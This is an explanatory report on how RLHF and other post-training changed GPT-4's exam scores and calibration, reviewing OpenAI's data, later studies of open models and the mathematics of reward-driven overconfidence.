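# What RLHF did to GPT-4's exam scores and calibration

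## What OpenAI measured on GPT-4

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It then adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after RLHF on two multiple-choice tests. Exam scores barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, but the probabilities that the model gave to possible answers became a much poorer guide to which answers were right.

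The two results bear on debates about the alignment tax and the superficial alignment hypothesis. The alignment tax is the capability or other useful property that a model loses when developers train it to behave as intended. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it only the form in which to use them.

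### The two models

A base model is a language model that has been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to continue text. According to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4, the base model can respond to a question in many ways far from what the user wanted. A common remedy is a few-shot prompt, which puts several solved examples before the real question so that the most natural continuation is an answer in the same format.

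Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts with the desired responses, followed by RLHF. In the usual RLHF method, described in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred response higher. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model towards responses that earn high scores. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) presents RLHF as a response to the limits of SFT, whose examples vary in quality and often fail to capture people's subtler preferences.

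For GPT-4, OpenAI added another source of reward. It gave copies of the model a written rubric and had them classify responses, rewarding GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. OpenAI also mentions extra SFT data, but it withheld the rest of the training method, the model's size and the make-up of its data, citing competition and safety. The model it calls the RLHF model therefore went through several post-training steps, and outsiders cannot attribute a change in the scores to any one of them.

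### The exam comparison

OpenAI collected recent past papers and bought practice exams from 2022 and 2023. The before-and-after comparison used 28 sets of multiple-choice questions from this collection. Fifteen were from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. The rest included the law school admission test (LSAT), parts of the SAT and GRE, two mathematics competitions, a chemistry olympiad, a self-assessment program for doctors (MKSAP) and three theory exams for sommeliers. The comparison did not include the bar exam, on which GPT-4 got its best-known score.

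Each prompt began with solved problems in a similar format, each with an explanation followed by the correct letter. The model then wrote its own explanation for the new question before giving a letter. OpenAI sampled the explanation at a temperature of 0.3, which makes the choice of each token slightly random. For most subjects, OpenAI developed the procedure on a parallel set of exams. It ran each final exam once.

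The solved problems in the prompt help the base model by showing what kind of text should follow, so it can score well without any training in following instructions. OpenAI left the free-response questions out of the comparison because its method there probably rewarded instruction following, which would have favoured the RLHF model. The exam test thus measures what each model can do when the prompt already shows the format. From the two averages, OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability."

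In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that RLHF does not improve exam performance and that "without active effort, it actually degrades it." OpenAI did not explain what that effort involved. The 74.0% score therefore comes from a version of RLHF that OpenAI had worked on until the losses were gone, or nearly gone. It shows that a developer can avoid a large loss on exams of this kind, but not that RLHF is harmless by default. OpenAI had evidently seen cases where RLHF lowered exam performance.

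### How much the average can bear

OpenAI published the 28 pairs of scores without any measure of uncertainty. The statistics below are this report's own calculations from those pairs and the number of questions in each set.

Although the average scores are nearly identical, the mean absolute difference on individual sets is 5.5 points. The RLHF model scored higher on 13 sets and lower on 15, with differences ranging from a loss of 13.3 points on AP Microeconomics to a gain of 13.4 on AP Chemistry. The table shows the largest differences and two of the biggest sets.

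| Exam set | Questions | Base model | RLHF model | Difference (points) | Difference (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 | +8 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 | +3 |
| Chemistry olympiad, local section | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +11.6 | +7 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 | +4 |
| Certified Sommelier | 298 | 83.2% | 86.2% | +3.0 | +9 |
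| MKSAP (medicine) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −3.2 | −34 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 | −4 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 | −4 |

Most of these swings are what one would expect from short tests. Twelve points on the AMC 12 is three questions out of 25. When OpenAI ran the same post-trained model with and without image input, its scores differed by two questions out of 55 on the AP English Literature questions, which contain no images. The table is therefore not evidence that RLHF improved GPT-4's knowledge of chemistry or reduced its knowledge of economics.

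If the 28 sets are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from about −2.3 to +2.9 points. This rules out a large average effect on exams like these, but not a small one. Even a two-point loss would matter, since at this level of accuracy it would mean about 8% more wrong answers. The interval is probably too narrow, because some sets are closely related, such as the three sommelier exams.

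Which model scores higher also depends on how the average is weighted. OpenAI gave every set equal weight, so 25 competition problems count as much as 1,080 medical questions. Weighting every question equally reverses the order and puts the base model ahead, with about 2,604 of 3,338 questions correct (78.0%) against about 2,597 (77.8%) for the RLHF model. The reversal comes from the medical set, where the RLHF model got 34 fewer questions right, while it got 27 more right on all the other sets combined.

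OpenAI usually took the model's letter answer directly from its explanation, but on several exams a mismatch in the code meant that it sampled the letter in a separate step. This inconsistency adds some doubt to the results without clearly pointing in either direction. Three of the four gains of ten points or more come from those exams, but so do five losses. OpenAI believed the effect was minimal.

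The other irregularity is overlap with the training data. OpenAI found text from 39% of the LSAT questions and 82% of the AP English Literature questions in GPT-4's pretraining data. Both models had the same pretraining, so this overlap gives neither an obvious advantage, but some questions may test memory of the text. OpenAI did not check the RLHF data for exam questions, but thought overlap there was unlikely because that dataset is far smaller.

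### A second test, on medical questions

Outsiders cannot repeat the exam comparison from what OpenAI published. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) criticizes the report's exam results in general because the question sets are not available, which makes the results hard to replicate or assess. Repeating the before-and-after comparison would also require the base model.

Nori, King and colleagues (2023), four of them at Microsoft and one at OpenAI, did get access to the base model. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, they tested it and the tuned version on practice material for the United States medical licensing exam and on several public medical benchmarks. The base model scored 3–5% higher, and they concluded that tuning for safety and instruction following can affect performance on medical benchmarks.

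The following comparison is again our own calculation, from the scores Nori and colleagues published. With five solved examples in the prompt, the base model scored higher on 16 of 18 components, tied on one and lost on one, with an average lead of 2.5 points. With no examples, it led on all 18, by an average of 3.7 points. The lead without examples is surprising if one expects a base model to need examples before it will answer at all. Part of the explanation may be that Nori and colleagues restricted the output to the valid answer letters, which removes most of the ways a base model can stray from the question.

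Nori and colleagues may have found a loss where OpenAI's average shows none because they had the models answer at once, with a single letter, whereas OpenAI let them write an explanation first. Working through a problem in words might make up for some of the immediate recall lost in post-training. Subject matter may also explain the difference. On MKSAP, the one medical set in OpenAI's own comparison, the RLHF model lost 3.2 points even with explanations, close to the gap that Nori and colleagues reported. One set is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the medical results make a small real loss, at least in some subjects, more plausible than it would seem from the 28-set average alone.

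### A benchmark on which RLHF helped

The TruthfulQA benchmark pairs questions with false answers that are statistically tempting, such as common sayings and misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on it than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it did far better. In one of OpenAI's examples, the RLHF model rejects the proverb that you can't teach an old dog new tricks and picks the answer that you can.

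Training on text prediction rewards a model for giving a popular saying high probability, whether or not the saying is true. The base model may therefore have had the information to answer correctly and still favoured the saying. On that reading, RLHF changed which knowledge the model used. The scores fit equally well with RLHF having taught the model something new about truth, and OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions. Either way, OpenAI's results do not support the general claim that RLHF leaves benchmark scores unchanged.

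### Calibration before and after

The second comparison was about calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a language model is given a question with options A to D, it assigns each letter a probability of being the next token. We call these the option probabilities. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the options it gives a probability of 80% are correct.

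The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the probabilities into bins, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of cases in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *M* is the number of bins, *n<sub>b</sub>* the number of cases in bin *b*, and *N* the total number of cases. In a made-up example with 100 option probabilities, sixty are 0.05, and those options are right 5% of the time, so the gap in that bin is zero. The other forty are 0.90, but those options are right only 70% of the time, so the gap is 0.20. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08.

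OpenAI ran this test on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and plotted accuracy against confidence for each model. The base model's plot follows the diagonal closely, with an ECE of 0.007. The post-trained model's plot, labelled "ppo" (evidently after the reinforcement learning algorithm), has an ECE of 0.074. OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly." The probable reason is that reinforcement learning pushes a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward, which is how *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) explained a similar result.

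OpenAI's way of calculating the ECE makes the error of 0.074 look smaller than another common method would. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) counts only the model's top answer, the one given the highest probability. OpenAI pooled all four options and treated each as a separate case that is either right or wrong, which corresponds to what *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the binary version. Suppose a model always gives its top answer a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05, and the top answer is right 70% of the time. Its confidence in its top answers is then 15 points too high. Each of the other options is right 10% of the time on average, a gap of only 5 points, so the pooled ECE is (0.15 + 3 × 0.05) / 4 = 0.075. OpenAI's figure could therefore reflect overconfidence of about 15 points in the top answers, though other patterns would produce the same number.

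The released model's probabilities can still be useful. Nori and colleagues found that on the medical licensing questions, the answers the released GPT-4 chose with an average probability of 0.96 were right about 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time. The researchers didn't publish these figures for the base model, so their result measures the released model's calibration on these questions but not how post-training changed it.

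OpenAI's calibration plots don't include an accuracy score for either model, and ECE doesn't measure accuracy. A model that gave every option a probability of 0.25 would have an ECE of zero, because exactly one option in four is right. ECE can rise because a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, or because its accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same. OpenAI reported that the base model scored 86.4% on MMLU, but gave no matching score for the RLHF model. The exam results make a large fall in accuracy unlikely, but they come from other questions and from a procedure in which the model wrote an explanation before answering.

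Later papers have reprinted the plots with slightly different descriptions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) presents them as GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, while OpenAI used the broader terms "pre-trained" and "post-trained". The newer description goes a little beyond the evidence, because OpenAI did not publish a plot for the stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cautions that the plots concern a multiple-choice test and do not measure the calibration of text that a model generates freely. OpenAI also did not publish option probabilities for the 28 exam sets, so it is unknown how well either model's confidence matched its accuracy on those exams.

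## Other models compared before and after post-training

Anyone can repeat OpenAI's comparison on models such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, whose developers have released both base and post-trained versions. Developers rarely publish such results themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public documentation of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They call the GPT-4 report a notable exception. Most of the later evidence therefore comes from outside researchers testing open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

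### The alignment tax

Papers on the alignment tax often cite InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions and described in 2022. Its benchmark scores tended to fall during reinforcement learning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) says that OpenAI countered this by mixing pretraining into the reinforcement learning stage. Some updates then train the model to earn higher reward, while others train it to predict ordinary text, as in pretraining. Predicting text helps preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

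Researchers define "alignment tax" differently. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) uses it only for the loss of pretrained abilities when developers first align a model, and treats conflicts between goals in later rounds of tuning as a separate problem. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, count lost calibration as part of the tax. By their definition, GPT-4's loss of calibration was an alignment tax even though its average exam score didn't fall.

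Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, were the first to show in detail how the tax depends on model size. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with RLHF and tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The small models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, when the prompt contained no solved examples. When the prompt did contain solved examples, they scored about the same as before RLHF.

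The gains may come more from format than from ability. When Bai and colleagues applied the same training to models specialized in Python, the large ones got better at writing code, but putting a few code examples in the base model's prompt worked slightly better. The losses in small models may be due to the training data rather than size, because the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from judgements of text unlike their own.

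GPT-4 scored about the same on exams before and after RLHF. This fits the pattern in other large models tested with solved examples in the prompt, which OpenAI also used. As with InstructGPT, though, OpenAI had to work to keep RLHF from lowering scores.

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) took two models that their developers had already post-trained and tuned them further on the human preference data that Bai's team had collected. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. They averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following. After training on all the harmlessness data, the average fell from 76.86 to 71.44 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct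 and from 81.52 to 80.03 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

How much a model loses depends heavily on the data. The Llama model lost only 1.08 points when trained on a random 5% of the same data. When trained on a 5% sample chosen to avoid pairs likely to disturb the model, it lost 0.93 points and learned the preferences better than it did from the full set. These models did not start as base models, so the loss might not count as an alignment tax under the narrow definition in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They also had more skill to lose than a base model, because their developers had already trained them in some of what the test covers.

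### Option probabilities in open models

The finding that RLHF hurt calibration has held up better than the finding that it left exam scores equal. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared Llama-2-70B with and without RLHF on three sets of factual questions and found that RLHF generally made the model's probabilities less reliable.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the training or the chat format causes the overconfidence. A chat template adds markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Base models normally run without one, so a simple before-and-after test changes the prompt as well as the model. The researchers gave six base models MMLU questions in a plain prompt, then tested the post-trained versions with both that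 prompt and the chat template. In each test, they recorded the probabilities of the letters A to D.

| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: post-trained, plain prompt | Accuracy: post-trained, template | ECE: base | ECE: post-trained, plain prompt | ECE: post-trained, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
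| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points (0.131). The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE, so most of the damage to calibration came with post-training itself. That increase in ECE ranged from 2 points in the larger Llama to 32 in the smaller Gemma.

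The accuracy gains are weaker evidence. The prompts contained no solved examples, which puts base models at a disadvantage. The test also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracy figures are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests it had 285 questions, or five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With that many questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about five points.

The ECE figures are probably on a different scale from GPT-4's much lower 0.074. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe pooling all four options, as OpenAI did, but their numbers fit a calculation that uses only the top answer. With the template, Gemma 3 4B is right 58% of the time and has an ECE of 0.42. A model that was almost 100% sure of every top answer would get that ECE if only top answers counted, and about 0.21 if all four options were pooled. On the top-answer scale, GPT-4's ECE could be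 about 0.15, close to the average rise in the open models.

Hu and colleagues also found that post-training worsened calibration but changed accuracy little on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They compared the base and post-trained versions of seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy rose in three and fell in four, never by more than three points. ECE rose in all seven, from between 0.02 and 0.07 to between 0.33 and 0.66. They also measured confidence directly on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the average rose from about 40% in the base models to over 90% after post-training. ECE rose in these models because they became more confident, with little change in how often they were right. OpenAI's plots don't establish whether the same is true of GPT-4.

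Results are less uniform when confidence is measured in other ways. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs’ Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) scored each option by the probability of its full text instead of its letter. ECE fell after alignment in some cases, including Llama-3-8B on MMLU's humanities questions and Qwen-72B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. In those same cases, static calibration error, a stricter measure that includes the confidence in every option, rose or hardly changed. When they scored the option letters and used the stricter measure, calibration worsened in every model on every task.

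OpenAI's test of GPT-4 used option letters and counted every option, so it resembles the conditions under which Oh and Hwang found consistent harm. The exceptions they found suggest that post-training may not harm every kind of probability equally. They also found that OLMo-7B deteriorated most and Qwen2-72B least on every task, with the other models in nearly the same order each time. They attribute this to differences in the developers' alignment data and algorithms. If they are right, developers can partly control the size of the loss.

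### Short answers to factual questions

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five pairs of models produce their own answers to 22,267 questions instead of choosing from listed options. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works that are often obscure. Software checked each short answer against a list of accepted names. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

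ECE rose in all five pairs. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.018 to 0.262, and the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose from 38 to 596.

The paper's main table also shows LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy falling from 55.3% to 45.6%, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a gain on MMLU with the same model. Differences between the tests could explain the opposite results. Post-training might weaken recall of obscure names while improving a model's ability to choose among options. Huang's test also favored the base models by giving them two solved examples and the post-trained models none, whereas the MMLU test put base models at a disadvantage. Name matching can also miss a correct answer if a chatty model phrases it unexpectedly.

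However, the fall in accuracy may not be real. An appendix to the same paper gives results by dataset, and there LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy rises from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. Combined, those figures imply a rise from about 39% to 51%. The two sets of accuracy figures cannot both be right for the same models and questions, so the paper is poor evidence for an alignment tax on factual recall. The calibration result is more reliable because ECE rises in both tables.

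Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of the chat template. They conclude that changes in the model's weights account for most of the added confident errors, but their counts don't support this for every model.

| Model | Base, two solved examples | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
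| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the post-trained models still made between 4.1 and 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the weights clearly matter. But removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors in Mistral, two-thirds in Qwen and 85% in LLaMA. The template had a much larger effect here than Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on MMLU. A chat format may affect written answers more than multiple-choice ones. The two papers also use different measures, and a modest shift in confidence can push many answers past a 95% threshold while changing the average gap between confidence and accuracy much less.

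### Which stage of training does the damage

Like GPT-4, released "instruct" models usually go through several stages of post-training, so comparing one with its base model seldom isolates the effect of RLHF. The experiment by Bai and colleagues comes closer to isolating it because it had no supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, but its before-and-after benchmarks measured accuracy, not calibration.

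Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained LLaMA-7B themselves to measure the effect of each stage separately. SFT generally raised ECE, and more passes through the data usually raised it further. Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses generated by a GPT model, harmed calibration more than conversations written by volunteers did. The researchers then applied PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used on GPT-4, to the Alpaca-trained model and found no significant further rise in ECE.

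This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. GPT-4 had ranked the responses used to train the reward model, so the feedback did not come directly from people. Zhu and colleagues also ran PPO with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA limited the damage to calibration in their SFT experiments, and it may have done the same here. The SFT model was also already overconfident when PPO began, so the result is only weak evidence of how PPO would affect a well-calibrated model.

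Huang and colleagues found further deterioration at each stage in Tülu 3, an open model family built on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The stages were SFT, DPO, and then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, and the developers released the weights after each one. The first two columns of figures below give shares of all questions. The last gives the share of confident answers that were wrong, which should be at most 5% in a model that is well calibrated at this level of confidence.

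| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, but much of that increase came from the model giving more confident answers, both right and wrong. The error rate among confident answers roughly tripled. SFT accounts for a little under half of that rise and the two later stages for the rest. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's tables give three different counts of confident errors for this base model, from 23 to 63. Neither later stage is RLHF with a reward model fitted to human preferences, so even this stage-by-stage comparison doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's method on GPT-4.

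### Stated confidence

Chatbot users rarely see token probabilities, but they can ask the chatbot how sure it is. Tian and colleagues compared this stated confidence with model probabilities in closed models, including GPT-4. The developers didn't give access to token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the frequency of the most common answer as an estimate of the model's probability. They then asked the model for an answer and the probability that it was correct.

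GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than its sampled probabilities on all three question sets. Its ECE was 0.024 against 0.078 on TriviaQA, 0.201 against 0.219 on science exam questions, and 0.350 against 0.445 on TruthfulQA. Asking for four possible answers with a probability for each lowered the ECE of its stated confidence to 0.056 on the science questions and 0.198 on TruthfulQA. GPT-4 therefore still had some information about its uncertainty after post-training, and could report it when asked in the right way. But Claude 1's stated confidence in a single answer was worse calibrated than its sampled probabilities on the science questions. Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence had a lower ECE on all three sets, but on TriviaQA it was less useful than the sampled probabilities for picking out the answers most likely to be right.

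Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite in their six newer open models. With the chat template, ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 when the models stated a percentage, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 for the option probabilities. Part of this gap comes from a different procedure, in which the models rated each of the four options separately, including the three wrong ones. A model that answered "90%" every time would have an ECE of 0.65, even if it could usually pick the right option when it saw all four together.

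They also found that stated confidence in the same answer was 18 percentage points higher, on average, when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own reply than when it came from the user. A person who asks a chatbot to check its previous answer is in the first situation, which is the less favourable one.

Overconfidence also appears when an open model rates only the answer it chose. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B stated an average confidence of 92% on TriviaQA questions but was right 72% of the time. Its confidence stayed between 91% and 93% through 437 steps of reinforcement learning, even though the reward included a term for accurate confidence. The training was only lightly tuned, so other settings might have worked. Still, Tian and colleagues' good results with GPT-4 don't hold for all post-trained models.

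### Models trained to reason

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which raises the question of when to measure their confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first learned by SFT from a stronger model's correct solutions, and the second by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the stronger model gave token-by-token guidance on solutions the smaller model had written.

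The researchers measured the model's confidence by how sharply its probabilities concentrated on a few tokens, and tested whether higher confidence went with better results. Given one problem it would solve and one it wouldn't, the model trained by reinforcement learning was more confident about the solvable one only 32% of the time before any reasoning, which is worse than chance. The figure was 59% for the model before this training and 64% after distillation.

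The models ranked differently after their reasoning was complete. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote. When they counted only the most confident 10% of solutions, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but fell from 59.8% to 54.4% for the SFT model and from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled one. More than half of the reinforcement learning model's gain came from one competition, AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

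Li and colleagues measured how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, which is different from calibration. A model can rank its answers perfectly and still be 20 points too confident in all of them. They also started from a post-trained model, so the experiment doesn't show what the original post-training did. But they found that confidence can be misleading at the start of a response and informative by the end, a difference that can't be detected from the probabilities of four answer letters alone.

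## Why reward training distorts a model's probabilities

Pretraining scores a model on the probability it gave to the text that came next, while reinforcement learning scores it on the response it produced. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a well-calibrated model overconfident without changing which answers it gives the highest probability.

### Log loss and calibration

Next-token training uses log loss, in which the penalty is −ln of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Suppose a model meets many similar questions with two possible answers, and A is right in a share *p* of them. If the model always gives A the probability *q*, its expected loss and the slope of that loss are

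$$L(q) = -p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q), \qquad L'(q)=\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule. If A is right 80% of the time, assigning it a probability of 0.8 gives an expected loss of 0.50. Assigning it 0.988 gives 0.89, which is worse than the 0.69 from always assigning 0.5.

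This argument concerns frequencies in text, which can differ from the truth. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) notes that log loss leads to calibration when the training data represent the task. Exam papers with answer keys probably help, because the letter after "Answer:" is usually correct. Even base models can be poorly calibrated in other formats. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found good calibration when the prompt listed lettered options, but much worse calibration when "none of the above" replaced one of them. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

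### The effect of a reward

In RLHF, developers usually maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, multiplied by a weight β. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

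Here *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the starting model's probability for response *y*, π(*y*) is the new probability and *r*(*y*) is the reward. The new probabilities must add up to one, so at the maximum the derivative of *J* is the same for every response. This means that *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)) is a constant, and solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}p_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

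With two answers, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/β).

Suppose a starting model gives A a probability of 0.8 on questions where A is right 80% of the time. If a grader who never makes a mistake gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of A by *e*<sup>3</sup>, or about 20. This raises the odds from 4:1 to about 80:1, and the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.988. Lowering β to 0.1 weakens the penalty and raises the probability above 0.999.

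The model still prefers A after training, so its accuracy stays at 80% on a test that counts only its top answer. But its confidence in A is now 19 points too high. If the model instead picks its answer at random according to its probabilities, training raises its accuracy from 68% to 79%, because it now seldom picks B.

In this example, the preferred answer changes only if the reward favours B by more than 0.28 points. The change lowers accuracy if the grader is wrong and raises it if the starting model was wrong, as may have happened with the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

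The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. Training also usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, and people mostly judge conversational replies, not answers to multiple-choice questions. The calculation therefore gives a reason to expect overconfidence in GPT-4, but not a way to predict how much.

### Undoing the change with a temperature

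If the change only exaggerates the differences between probabilities, adjusting the temperature can reverse it. Applying a temperature *T* means raising each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescaling them all to add up to one. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together, and temperatures below 1 push them apart. Accuracy doesn't change, because the options stay in the same order.

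RLHF is exactly a temperature change in the special case where the reward for each response is ln *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*). The formula then gives probabilities proportional to *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)<sup>1+1/β</sup>. With β at 0.2, the exponent is 6, so a temperature of 6 restores the original probabilities.

The error-free grader's reward doesn't have this form, but its effect is close to a temperature change over much of the range. The table shows the results for three types of question with the same β of 0.2, then after applying a single temperature chosen to correct the middle type.

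| How often A is right | Starting probability of A | After RLHF | After a temperature of 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.988 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9994 | 0.91 |

Anthropic's researchers tried this correction on a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that the model looked very poorly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. The result is more convincing because the researchers used the same temperature for all three instead of fitting one to each. If 2.5 exactly reversed the effect of RLHF, then RLHF would have raised an answer's probability in a two-way choice from 80% to 97%.

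The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct. OpenAI didn't publish a temperature-adjusted version of its GPT-4 calibration plot, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that model's error such an adjustment would remove.

### The dispute over GPT-4's calibration plot

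OpenAI's plot confused many readers when it came out in March 2023. Damien Laird, who writes about forecasting, at first thought it meant that post-training had made GPT-4 a much worse forecaster. He says comments by Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, helped clear this up. The plot concerns the probabilities the model gives to its outputs, not the probabilities it writes in them. In Laird's example, a chatbot asked for a forecast might write "90%" while giving that output a probability of 80%.

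Christiano argued that a model's probability of choosing an answer need not equal its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. If a model's information favours A over B by 80% to 20%, a user generally wants it to answer "A", or better still "probably A", every time, rather than "B" one time in five. For a base model with a suitable prompt, the two probabilities are the same because the model learned to match the frequencies of text. After RLHF, the probability of "A" measures how consistently the model will give that answer.

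Others in the discussion replied that only truth should matter on a plain factual question, so a reward that tracked truth properly would keep the two probabilities together. But suppose the reward depends only on the answer, and A has probability *p* of being correct. A model that chooses A with probability *q* then has an expected reward of *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). When *p* is above one half, this rises with *q* and is highest at *q* = 1, however accurate the grader. To keep *q* equal to *p*, the reward would have to use a proper scoring rule, which scores the probability itself. Ordinary RLHF doesn't use one, so Christiano's account fits the method OpenAI used.

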